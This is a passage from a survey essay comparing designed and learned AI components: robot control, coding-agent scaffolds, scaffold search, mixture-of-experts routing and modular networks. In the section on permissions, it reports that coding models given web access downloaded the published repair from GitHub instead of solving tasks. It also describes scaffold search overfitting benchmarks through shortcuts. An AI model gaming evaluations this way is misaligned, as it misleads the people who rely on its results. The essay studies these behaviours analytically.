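where engineers choose the two constants. With k_p = 100 and k_d = 10, a joint that is 0.1 radians short of its target and turning towards it at 0.3 radians per second receives a force of 10 − 3 = 7 newton-metres. The first term pulls the joint towards the target, and the second slows it down so that it doesn't overshoot. π0.5 has no additional motion planner or collision check, so it has less designed protection than Waymo's cars, although a slow arm in a kitchen can also do less harm.

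Balance is a harder control problem, and learning has moved into lower levels of control there. In January 2026 Figure, which makes humanoid robots, announced that a learned controller for whole-body movement had replaced more than 100,000 lines of its hand-written code. Learning offers less benefit for a single joint, because the formula above takes little computation and engineers understand its behavior very well.

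## Language-model agents: fixed workflows or trained behaviour

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to repair a program or look something up. This software, called a scaffold or harness, gives the model tools and memory and sets the order of steps. The model and its scaffold together form an agent. People write most scaffolds by hand, so a developer who wants an agent to work differently can either rewrite the scaffold or train the model. Researchers have compared these options most closely in software repair, where they can run tests to check whether a repair worked.

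### What a scaffold contains

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a fairly typical coding scaffold. It gives the model written instructions and ten tools for reading, searching and editing files, fetching web pages, keeping a plan, and typing commands into a shell, the text interface of a computer. The scaffold shows the model the current plan at every turn.

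The scaffold also manages memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long repair can exceed it. As the conversation approaches the limit, the scaffold replaces old tool outputs with short stubs and stores the originals, which the model can retrieve. If that doesn't free enough space, the model summarises the oldest part of the conversation.

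Other parts of the scaffold guard against mistakes. If the model makes the same tool call five times in a row, the scaffold prompts it to try something else, and after eight identical failures it ends the run. It also blocks the model from accessing files outside the project or overwriting a file it hasn't read. A permission layer then allows an action, forbids it, or requires approval, much like a validation layer in a self-driving car.

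Some scaffolds divide a task among several agents. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested one with three roles: a planner that splits up the task, an actor that carries out the pieces, and a rater that reviews progress and can ask for revisions.

### One repair, two ways

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) contrasts two well-known designs from 2024 for fixing software bugs, Agentless and SWE-agent. If a calendar program crashed when someone exported an event with no end time, Agentless would run once through a fixed pipeline of stages, while SWE-agent would work in a loop, responding to feedback.

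Agentless gives the model the bug report and a list of the project's files, and has it pick out the files that might contain the bug, then the relevant functions, then the exact lines. The model then writes several alternative repairs. Agentless tests them, discards the ones that fail, and picks the most common of the rest. The model never chooses the next step, so if it leaves out a relevant file at the start, no later step goes back for it.

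In a loop, the model might first run the export and read the error message. It then searches for the function the message names, opens the file, adds a check for a missing end time, and runs the export again. If a second crash occurs in the code that draws the calendar, the model can go there next. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of this kind in Qwen Code, a scaffold for Alibaba's Qwen models. Long runs are expensive because the scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step.

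With 2024 models, the fixed pipeline Agentless did better than SWE-agent, which runs the model in a loop. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from open-source projects, Agentless solved 32% of tasks with GPT-4o for about $0.70 each. SWE-agent solved 18% with the same model for about $2.50 each. But a loop can be simple. mini-SWE-agent, a later release from the SWE-agent team, has about 100 lines of code and gives the model little more than a shell.

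### Holding the model fixed

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked bug reports. They ran the models in mini-SWE-agent and two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode. They also repeated many runs unchanged, because an agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time. The table shows the share of tasks solved in the first run on a large subset that leaves out the 45 hardest tasks.

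| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7% | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 70.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5% | 66.6% | 69.7% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of scaffold. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same agent. Switching models changed 26%. Averaged over the four models in the table, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points.

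A scaffold can still work poorly with a particular model. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it did not prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. Of 34 runs that ended this way, 33 failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, so the ranking of scaffolds on one model is a poor guide to their ranking on another.

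Token use and cost varied more between scaffolds than scores did. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends 800. Over 50 steps, that comes to 830,000 tokens for Claude Code and 40,000 for mini-SWE-agent. But a model may take more steps in a simple scaffold, which is why DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) likewise reports that tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of forty, while success rates differed by 0 to 8 points.

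More engineering does not reliably help either. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with one fixed model on 50 repair tasks. Later releases did not solve significantly more tasks, although they used nearly twice as many tokens.

Some earlier studies reported much larger effects, but setup errors can be mistaken for differences in design. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

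### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

Fan and colleagues changed one part of their scaffold at a time. They used three models of different sizes from NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 family and one from Mistral. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified with a context window of 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Full scaffold | Without planning | Shell instead of ready-made tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
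| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% |

The smallest Nemotron model depended heavily on both planning and ready-made tools. Without planning, it ended 69% of its runs without editing anything, compared with 28% with planning. Without ready-made tools, it often called tools that no longer existed. The largest model did slightly better with only a shell, and its cost per task fell from $2.33 to $1.11 because it could combine several operations in one command. Planning made little difference to its accuracy but saved money by cutting out repeated checks after a repair.

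The Mistral model fits the pattern less well. It was the strongest of the four in the full scaffold, but its score fell by 23 points when it had only a shell, and in a third of those runs it never edited a file. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the same change raised its score by nearly 7 points. How much a model benefits from a tool therefore depends on its general ability, the task, and probably the behaviour it learned in training.

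Starace's results count more strongly against the idea that scaffolds matter less as models improve. He gave five models questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that require web searches, files and calculation. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right in a simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, after he excluded runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap from 28 points to 14. He had predicted that Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models he tested, would benefit less than the others.

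Two features of the experiment probably enlarged the gap. The simple loop had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so the comparison does not isolate the order of steps. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning before each answer to limit costs, and a planning stage may have made up for some of the lost reasoning. Liu and Han found weak evidence of this in a test on only 45 tasks, where turning off reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but did not lower it in the two fuller scaffolds.

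The evidence for teams of agents is also mixed. The three-role scaffold clearly beat the simple loop for all three Claude models on the harder questions, but its advantage for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 was too small to distinguish from chance. A simpler design, in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out, did about as well for Opus. For Gemini, it gave the best result of the experiment, 86% correct at $0.23 per correct answer. These results are only weak evidence about teams as large as the one that found the Navier–Stokes proof.

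### Training the behaviour into the model

Developers can also train a model to choose steps that a scaffold used to prescribe. In reinforcement learning on whole tasks, for example, the model tries to fix a bug in a real software project, working inside a scaffold until it stops. The model then gets a reward of 1 if its repair passes hidden tests and 0 if it doesn't, so no one has to specify when to search, edit or test. OpenAI trained the model behind its deep research tool (2025) in a similar way, on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks.

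This training has to adjust the probabilities of the exact text the model produced, which is harder when a scaffold shortens or reformats the conversation during a run. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore places a recorder between the model and the scaffold, so developers can train in an existing product without rewriting it.

A simpler method is to train a model to imitate recordings of successful runs. This can nearly double its score, but part of the gain may depend on the scaffold used to make the recordings. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compares models before and after such training. Both trained models in the table learned from runs recorded in the OpenHands scaffold.

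| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| The same model after SWE-Lego training | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| The same model after Nebius training | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

The worst result, 8.4%, occurred because the trained model wrote its tool calls in a format that OpenCode could not parse, so most runs contained no usable action. The Nebius model's 29-point drop in mini-SWE-agent is harder to explain. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of the problem to planning habits, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. But asking two trained models to start by writing a plan raised their scores by only about 2 points.

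Even so, much of what the models learned carried over. Thangarajah and colleagues tested four trained models in the three scaffolds other than OpenHands, and the trained model beat its untrained version in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning. A model can come to rely on the order in which its training scaffold presents past steps, or on the scaffold's reminders to stop and reflect. KAT-Coder's developers therefore train it in several scaffolds, for the same reason roboticists vary the lighting and friction in a simulator.

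Training on a variety of scaffolds may not be enough to improve a model's performance in a new one. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on runs from four scaffolds. Training raised its success rate in those scaffolds by an estimated 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, but they found no significant gain in a fifth, unfamiliar scaffold. The average success rate ranged from 2.1% in the worst of the four scaffolds to 9.3% in the best. Because the model solved so few tasks, it had few successes to learn from, and the result may not hold for larger models.

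Another option is to train the model and scaffold as a pair, giving up portability. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes a method that changes the tools during reinforcement learning as the model improves. Removing those tools afterwards lowered the success rate by up to 7.7 points. This is joint training in a loose sense, with the usual drawback that neither part works as well without the other.

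### What a model can absorb

In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) asked when a model can learn to work without its scaffold. They recorded small models solving puzzles with the help of a search program, then trained new models to imitate the whole process. Models of the same size never matched the original model with its scaffold, however much data they received. Larger models did. In a separate arithmetic task, a model trained to write longer chains of reasoning also matched the scaffolded model.

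The result was similar for competition mathematics. A scaffold that made 85 calls to a model with 1.7 billion weights and merged the attempts solved 43.6% of problems. The same model, trained to imitate the process in one pass, levelled off at about 36%. Training a model with 4 billion weights instead closed the gap.

There is a mathematical reason why size and length matter. If a model can answer only whether a passage joins two given rooms in a maze, a scaffold can still search the maze by keeping a list of the rooms reached so far and asking the model about each neighbour in turn until it finds the exit or runs out of rooms. Each question is trivial, but the search takes many steps in sequence. Under a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this search for every maze if it writes only a short chain of reasoning. It can with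 a long enough chain, because it can then keep the list itself.

### Letting a program design the scaffold

Because scaffolds are code, developers can also use language models to design them. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, gave a coding agent the source code, scores and full records of every scaffold tried so far, and asked it to write better ones. A typical search tested about 60 scaffolds in a few hours and covered instructions, memory, retrieval and the order of steps. The weights of the model inside the scaffold stayed fixed.

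On three text classification tasks, the best scaffold found this way was right 48.6% of the time, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one, which used more than four times as much added text. When the coding agent saw the detailed records as well as code and scores, the median scaffold it proposed scored 50.0% on the search tasks. Without the records, the median was 34.6%.

Some of these gains carried over to other models. Using one model, Lee and colleagues searched for a way to retrieve solved examples for olympiad mathematics, then tested it on four others. All five improved, by 4.7 points on average. Most of the improvement came from retrieval itself, since a standard keyword search already gave 3.4 points.

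Later work casts more doubt on scaffold search. On Terminal-Bench, Lee and colleagues searched for scaffolds and scored them on the same 89 tasks, which favours scaffolds that fit those tasks by luck. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared scaffold search with repeated attempts at each task. On a revised Terminal-Bench, three models averaged 68.2% with the original scaffold, 67.4% after the search, and 72.3% when the model made five attempts and chose the best. Search did help in unfamiliar games with detailed feedback. On ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out each game's rules, adapting the scaffold to the game beat repeated refinement by 80%.

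In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) split the gains from scaffold search into three parts. To measure overfitting, they disabled shortcuts that fitted only the benchmark and recorded the drop in success. To measure the effect of extra attempts alone, they gave the original scaffold as much computation as the new one. The remainder might be real improvement. In one search on SWE-bench, success rose by 27.1 points, of which about 6 came from shortcuts and 6 from computation, leaving about 15. Across 21 searches with significant gains, the average shares were 54% overfitting, 14% computation and 32% remainder.

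The most extreme overfitting occurred on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has to find and move objects. One search produced a 503-line program that listed the likely places for 47 objects and included fixed procedures for heating, cooling and cleaning them. The program solved every task in the search set without calling the language model. The search was meant to find a better way to use a learned model, but its result resembled older hand-coded systems and was suited to one simulated house.

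Even when a scaffold really improves a model's results, it may only make the model more consistent. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, searched for a scaffold to help a 20-billion-weight model predict criminal charges from case descriptions. With one attempt per case, the small model in the new scaffold beat a 120-billion-weight model in the original scaffold by 16 points. With 64 attempts, the larger model found the right answer at least once in 60% of cases and the smaller one in 56%. The new scaffold had mostly helped the small model succeed more often on cases it could already solve occasionally.

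Search can also waste a lot of effort. In *HELIX* (2026), only 2 of 64 evolved scaffolds beat the original, and 23 solved nothing. Using a stronger model to design the scaffold helps. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports that the best scaffold built for a weaker model corrected 1,717 of its errors and turned 105 correct answers into wrong ones. The weaker model also improved, but less, with a scaffold it had written itself.

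### When feedback is slow

Automated search and reinforcement learning both need many trials, which is a problem if each trial takes a long time. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, calculate that a million checks of one hour each, done in sequence, would take 114 years. They argue that human-designed steps become more valuable as feedback slows down. If each candidate has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of M candidates succeeds is

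1 − (1 − p)^M.

Suppose there is time for only 60 tests. If each has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 45%. If a designed sequence of steps raises the chance per test to 5%, the overall chance rises to about 95%. With 10,000 tests, at least one success would be almost certain either way.

Rozanov and colleagues tried this on code for graphics processors, which takes minutes to compile and test. Their scaffold first gets the code to run, then makes it correct, and then makes it fast, as a human programmer would. With models of several sizes, it did better than methods that combine these goals in a single score. The experiment doesn't show what happens when feedback takes weeks instead of minutes.

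### Which parts a better model makes unnecessary

Some parts of a scaffold, such as a reminder to plan or a tool that makes editing easier, make up for a weakness of the model. Others supply something that training cannot put into the weights, such as the current contents of a file, the result of a test, or permission to delete a customer's data. Only the first kind seems likely to disappear as models improve.

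The first half of the prediction holds up fairly well. The largest Nemotron model no longer needed planning or ready-made tools, and Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well in mini-SWE-agent as in Claude Code. Mistral's trouble with a bare shell and Starace's results show that such parts can still help a strong model with a gap in its training.

Greater general ability does not overcome a limited context window. With a window of 32,000 tokens and no memory management, the largest Nemotron model solved 6.4% of repairs, fewer than the smallest one. With memory management, it solved between 51% and 58%. Averaged over all four models, the benefit of memory management fell from 35.7 points at 32,000 tokens to 2.7 at 128,000. Larger windows could therefore make memory management unnecessary for tasks of current length, though longer tasks would bring the problem back.

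There is no sign that models will stop needing access to outside information. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model was asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, and the original scaffold never retrieved the page it needed in 128 attempts. A scaffold found by searching over possible scaffolds changed the second query, retrieved the page 125 times, and led to 122 correct answers. *ImProver 2* (2026) reports that a scaffold for rewriting formal proofs helped both small and large models by showing them what remained to prove, along with relevant context.

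But that access can be very simple. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the shell from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 solved nearly as many of the hardest tasks as before, because the remaining tools could do the same work. Models also don't always use what a scaffold supplies. Fan and colleagues let models retrieve the exact text of old tool outputs, but in more than half of the test settings no model ever did. Retrieval did not improve accuracy over the short stubs alone. Complete records may still matter to a person who has to find out what an agent did.

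Permissions are different because they are meant to limit the agent, however capable it is. Liu and Han found that in early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published repair from GitHub in 71% of attempts. They discarded those runs and blocked the connection at the network level, outside the model's control. A more capable model would have been at least as able to find the answer online, so the block would still have been needed.

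## Specialised parts that arise in training or are added to general models

People design the separate parts of a scaffold, but a network trained as a whole can also develop parts that do different jobs without anyone planning them. Replacing a designed pipeline with learning may therefore remove the separate parts, or it may only mean that training determines them instead of people. The answer depends largely on what counts as a part, since a group of neurons may matter only for arithmetic and still be useless without the rest of the network.

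### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models have separate parts by design, though their developers don't give these parts subjects. In an ordinary transformer, each layer contains a feed-forward block that processes every token with the same weights. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this block with several, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The router multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix of learned weights, which gives each expert a score. The output is

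y = Σ g_i E_i(x),

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i is a weight calculated from its score. For experts that the router doesn't select, g_i is zero.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two for each token, and the router turns its scores into probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Only the first two experts process the token. In many models the router rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, which gives weights of 0.625 and 0.375. If their outputs are 4 and 8, the layer's output is 2.5 + 3 = 5.5. Selecting the top two provides no useful gradient, but the layer's output changes smoothly with the weights, so training can still use the final error to adjust the router.

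A router can fall into the habit of sending nearly everything to a few experts, which leaves the others with little to learn from. Developers therefore often add a load-balancing term to the loss:

n Σ f_i P_i.

Here n is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and P_i is its average probability. If each token goes to two of four experts and all four receive equal shares of the tokens, each f_i is 0.5 and each P_i is 0.25, so the term is 4 × 4 × 0.125 = 2. If every token goes to the same two experts with probabilities of 0.5 each, the term rises to 4.

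The main benefit is less computation per token. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained a model with 14 billion weights that uses about 1 billion for each token. After 130 billion tokens of training, a standard mixture of this size scored 37.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, compared with 33.0 for an ordinary model that also used 1 billion weights per token. The mixture doesn't save memory, since all the experts have to be loaded. Neither the prediction loss nor the load-balancing term rewards a division by subject, so there is no particular reason to expect one expert for law and another for biology.

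### What the experts specialise in

Researchers disagree about what the experts do. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, gave a language model 20 passages on which an expert had a large effect and asked it to describe the expert's function. A second model then used the description to pick out new passages that activated the expert, usually accurately. Most of the functions were narrow. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completed chemical word endings such as "-amine". A few were closer to covering a subject, such as one that worked mostly on patents and legal documents.

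According to *RouterInterp* (2026), the features that best predict an expert's use come from many unrelated topics, and routing depends on many features at once. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) explains why experts can be hard to label. Because the router only multiplies a vector by a matrix, tokens with similar vectors must go to similar experts. Any specialisation therefore reflects how the whole network represents text, which researchers don't understand well. When different models answered the same mathematics question, the experts they used overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions.

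Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, reconcile much of this by looking at the neurons inside the experts. For each kind of text, such as medicine or code, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most in each layer. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. The neurons specific to one kind of text were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also held neurons for other kinds. A subject can therefore have its own neurons and preferred experts even if no expert is dedicated to it.

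Broader divisions can be easier to see. In a model trained on text and images, *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found mostly text experts in the early layers and more image and mixed experts in later ones. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) also found separate text and image experts, mainly in the first and last layers. But the division varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that 56.2% of the experts in a Qwen model favoured either Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

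One test of specialisation is to keep only the experts a model uses most for a subject and delete the rest. With a quarter of its experts, the standard mixture in the EMO experiment lost about 10 points on tests of that subject, while EMO lost about 1. The two models have the same architecture, but during EMO's training, all tokens in a document had to share a limited pool of experts, those with the highest average probability across the document. Documents about medicine and football could use different pools without anyone labelling them. Tokens sent to similar experts formed groups such as health or US politics in EMO, but prepositions or proper names in the standard mixture.

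The load-balancing term at first worked against this constraint. When the developers calculated it over only a few documents, it spread each document's tokens across many experts. Calculating it over a much larger batch let different documents balance one another. The finished model performed about as well overall as the standard mixture. It scored 42.8 against 42.4 on MMLU, but 12.0 against 13.9 on a set of school mathematics problems. Wang, Bhagia and Min also retrained 32 of the experts separately and put them back. This improved the full model, but it still performed worse than the 32 experts alone. Developers can therefore get parts that work on their own without choosing what each one covers, but they have to design the training for it.

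### Neural module networks

In a neural module network, people choose the parts and learning fills them in. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, built such networks to answer questions about pictures. They defined five types of module, which locate things, shift attention, combine two regions, name a property, or check and count. To answer "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the system assembles a network for that question:

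1. One module marks the red regions of the picture, and another marks the circles.
2. A third shifts the marks for the circles upwards, to the area above them.
3. A fourth keeps only the places marked both as red and as above a circle.
4. A fifth checks whether anything is left, and answers yes or no.

A program called a parser analyses the grammar of each question to determine which modules to use and how to connect them. The modules learn together from the final answers. The module for "red" learns its task without anyone marking the red regions in the training pictures, because it appears in many different questions and has to work in all of them. On a set of artificial pictures with complicated questions, the method beat its competitors by up to 25 percentage points. Its advantage was smaller on real photographs, where many questions were simple.

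The parser was the weak point because it was fixed and its errors limited every later step. It reduced both "what is flying?" and "what are flying?" to the same expression, although the right answers might be "kite" and "kites". Andreas and colleagues therefore added an ordinary network that read the whole question and could also make sensible guesses, such as brown for the colour of a bear. The survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) traces the method's limitations to this parsing bottleneck. A later survey with the same main title, *Visual question answering* (2025), describes successors that also learned the layout, using reinforcement learning, although people still chose the kinds of module.

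### Do networks find a useful division by themselves?

With real data, nobody knows the ideal division, so it is hard to say how close a network has come. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, solved this by inventing tasks with known rules. In the simplest, each example has two inputs and a label c that says which rule applies, and the correct output is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂.

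One rule might be 2x₁ + x₂ and another x₁ − 3x₂. The tasks had between 2 and 32 rules, and each modular system had as many modules as there were rules. The researchers trained about 20,000 models of four kinds:

- a single network with no modules;
- a modular network that learned to weight its modules using both the inputs and the rule label;
- a modular network that used only the rule label for this, so the inputs couldn't distract it;
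- a modular network in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule.

The networks with assigned modules usually did best, and their advantage grew with the number of rules. Modular networks that learned the assignment generally beat single networks, but often only slightly, and with few rules a single network could do as well or better. The learned assignments also showed collapse, in which some modules went unused while others handled several rules. Collapse got worse as the number of rules rose and persisted in networks given only the rule label.

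Lack of data can't explain the failure, because every training step used new examples. The modular networks could represent the perfect division, but training didn't find it, much as gradient descent fails to find solutions to parity that a network can represent. However, the researchers did not tune the training settings for each model, and they suggest load balancing as a possible remedy. Their tasks also consist of cleanly separate rules, which probably makes a one-to-one division more valuable than it would be in ordinary language.

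Later work supports the idea that modules need suitable training. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024), one task was to identify several small photographs shown together. Modular networks with a learning method designed for them generalised better than both single networks and the same modular networks started from random weights. Another approach starts with no modules. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that a training penalty inspired by noise led to modular connections, which helped the network handle new combinations of familiar elements.

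### Divisions inside ordinary networks

Ordinary language models seem to develop some divisions without such help. Older language software tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, found names, worked out who did what to whom, and finally matched pronouns to people. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for these steps in Google's language model BERT by training small classifiers, called probes, to read each kind of information from the model's internal vectors. The steps appeared across the layers in the same order. But BERT could also revise an early interpretation using information from later layers, which a simple pipeline can't do.

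The resemblance is only approximate. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in Dutch and multilingual models, but its closer look at parts of speech did not support a neat sequence of stages. A probe shows only that information is present in a layer, and the model may not use it there. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested whether BERT uses information by removing it and measuring how much worse the model predicted words. When the words were visible to the model, probes could easily read parts of speech from every layer, but removing this information harmed predictions most at layer 11.

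The most extensive recent study also intervenes in the network. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, gave six language models 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by

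(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient,

where the gradient measures how strongly the neuron affects the preference for the right answer. A neuron whose activation changes from 2 to 0.5, with a gradient of 0.4, scores 0.6. The top 0.1% of neurons overlapped by 12.9% on average for two tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

Han and colleagues then replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with those from the alternative problem and tested the models on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% within the same domain and 2.5% in other domains. The separation was sharpest for language and weaker for social reasoning, where the figures were 7.9% and 2.0%. GPT-2, an old model that could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not separate those from one another. This makes it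 less likely that the groups just reflect shared vocabulary. The researchers suggest that separate neurons prevent learning in one domain from disturbing another. However, they chose the four domains based on research on the human brain, and many of the 46 tasks have never been used in brain studies.

Other methods give less clear results. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) selected the units that responded most strongly to a task and set them to zero. This did no more damage than removing random units, and on one mathematics test, removing the least active units did more damage. Removing the units selected for mathematics harmed reasoning about other people's beliefs more than removing the units selected for that reasoning. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) found that removing such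 social-reasoning units in 20 models had a greater effect than removing control units, but the effect was small.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers select the units. A neuron can respond strongly to a task without affecting the answer. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compared measures of response with measures of effect in an audit of 17 models. It found some language-specific structure in most of them, but which language's structure could be located, and how cleanly, depended on the measure.

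If removing some neurons harms a network's arithmetic but not its grammar, the network needs those neurons for arithmetic on the problems tested. This is evidence of specialisation, but *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) describes several ways to misread such a test. Setting a neuron to zero can disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the neuron's usual role. Removing a set of neurons can harm a task even if the set doesn't include every neuron the task depends on. Researchers also can't tell whether the harm was selective unless they test other tasks.

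The test also doesn't show that the neurons form a module an engineer could use. A part can be necessary without being sufficient, like a car's fuel pump. To show that a part works alone, researchers have to keep it and delete the rest. The EMO experiment did this, and the standard mixture performed badly.

### Specialised parts added to general models

People also attach parts to a general model, most often to let it take in images. An adapter like the one in Alibaba's speech recogniser can connect a separately trained image encoder to a frozen language model. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) notes that this makes training simple but limits how well the two work together, because the encoder can't adapt to the language model.

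*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers on nine kinds of structured data, including tables, graphs, time series and molecules, to assess how far language models have replaced specialised systems. It finds that specialised structure is usually "relocated rather than eliminated". Protein researchers, for example, added symbols for three-dimensional shape to the vocabulary of a model trained only on amino acid sequences. A system for tables kept a language model's representation of the text but added attention that follows the relations between entries. In other cases, the language model writes code or calls a specialised tool to do the calculation, as agents do.

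Sometimes the language model contributes little. Researchers removed it from three well-known forecasting systems in a study that Rezaee considers decisive for the systems it tested. The stripped-down versions were much smaller but did as well or better in most comparisons across thirteen datasets. Shuffling the input hardly changed the original systems' forecasts, although order is central to a time series.

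Equal accuracy can hide differences of this kind, so the review separates four abilities. Consider a list of friendships, "Ann knows Bob, Bob knows Cara", whose order doesn't matter:

| Ability | What it means for the list |
|---|---|
| Describe | The model can state that the order doesn't matter |
| Preserve | The text given to the model still contains every friendship |
| Compute | The model gives the same answer when someone reorders the list |
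| Learn | The model can acquire this behaviour from a realistic amount of data and computation |

Language models often generate a description of a rule that their own calculations break. In one experiment, changing only the way a graph was written as text shifted accuracy by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. Rezaee attributes this to a failure to preserve structure. But if every version of the text lists all the links, the structure is preserved and the model fails to compute with it correctly, so Rezaee's categories can be hard to apply. Another study redesigned the two parts of the language model that make it sensitive to order, which guaranteed that order would not matter and built the designed assumption back into the general model.

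The review also includes cases that favour general methods. MoLFormer, trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as strings of characters, beat networks designed for molecular graphs on several tasks. TabPFN makes strong predictions from tables without a language model, and its useful assumptions come mainly from training on artificial tables rather than from an architecture designed for tables. The review's conclusion therefore applies to language models that read structured data as text, and much less to learning in general, so it isn't contradicted by force fields that learn rotational symmetry from examples without equivariant networks.

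Its evidence has clear limits. Rezaee screened the papers alone, and a check against a second rater gave an agreement score of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 40% of the sources are preprints without a confirmed peer-reviewed venue, and coverage ranges from 21 references on graphs to one on code. There may also be publication bias, since researchers may be more likely to write a paper when adding a structural part improves results than when they find it unnecessary.

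The review contains no new experiment, but it proposes one. Researchers would create artificial tasks of increasing structural complexity c and measure

Δ(c) = L_general(c) − L_specialised(c),

the difference in loss between a language model and a network designed for the structure. Both would receive the same information and the same number of examples. If the gap did not grow with complexity, that would count against the idea that designed structure matters more as tasks become more complex.

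## Does the record show that general methods always win?

Designed parts have lost ground in most of the fields described so far, though few have disappeared. In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton treats this pattern as the main lesson of 70 years of AI research. He draws on four fields (chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision), and his argument has four steps:

1. Computing gets exponentially cheaper, so in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more compute becomes available.
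2. Researchers who plan as if compute were fixed build in their own knowledge of the task. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can eventually hold a system back.
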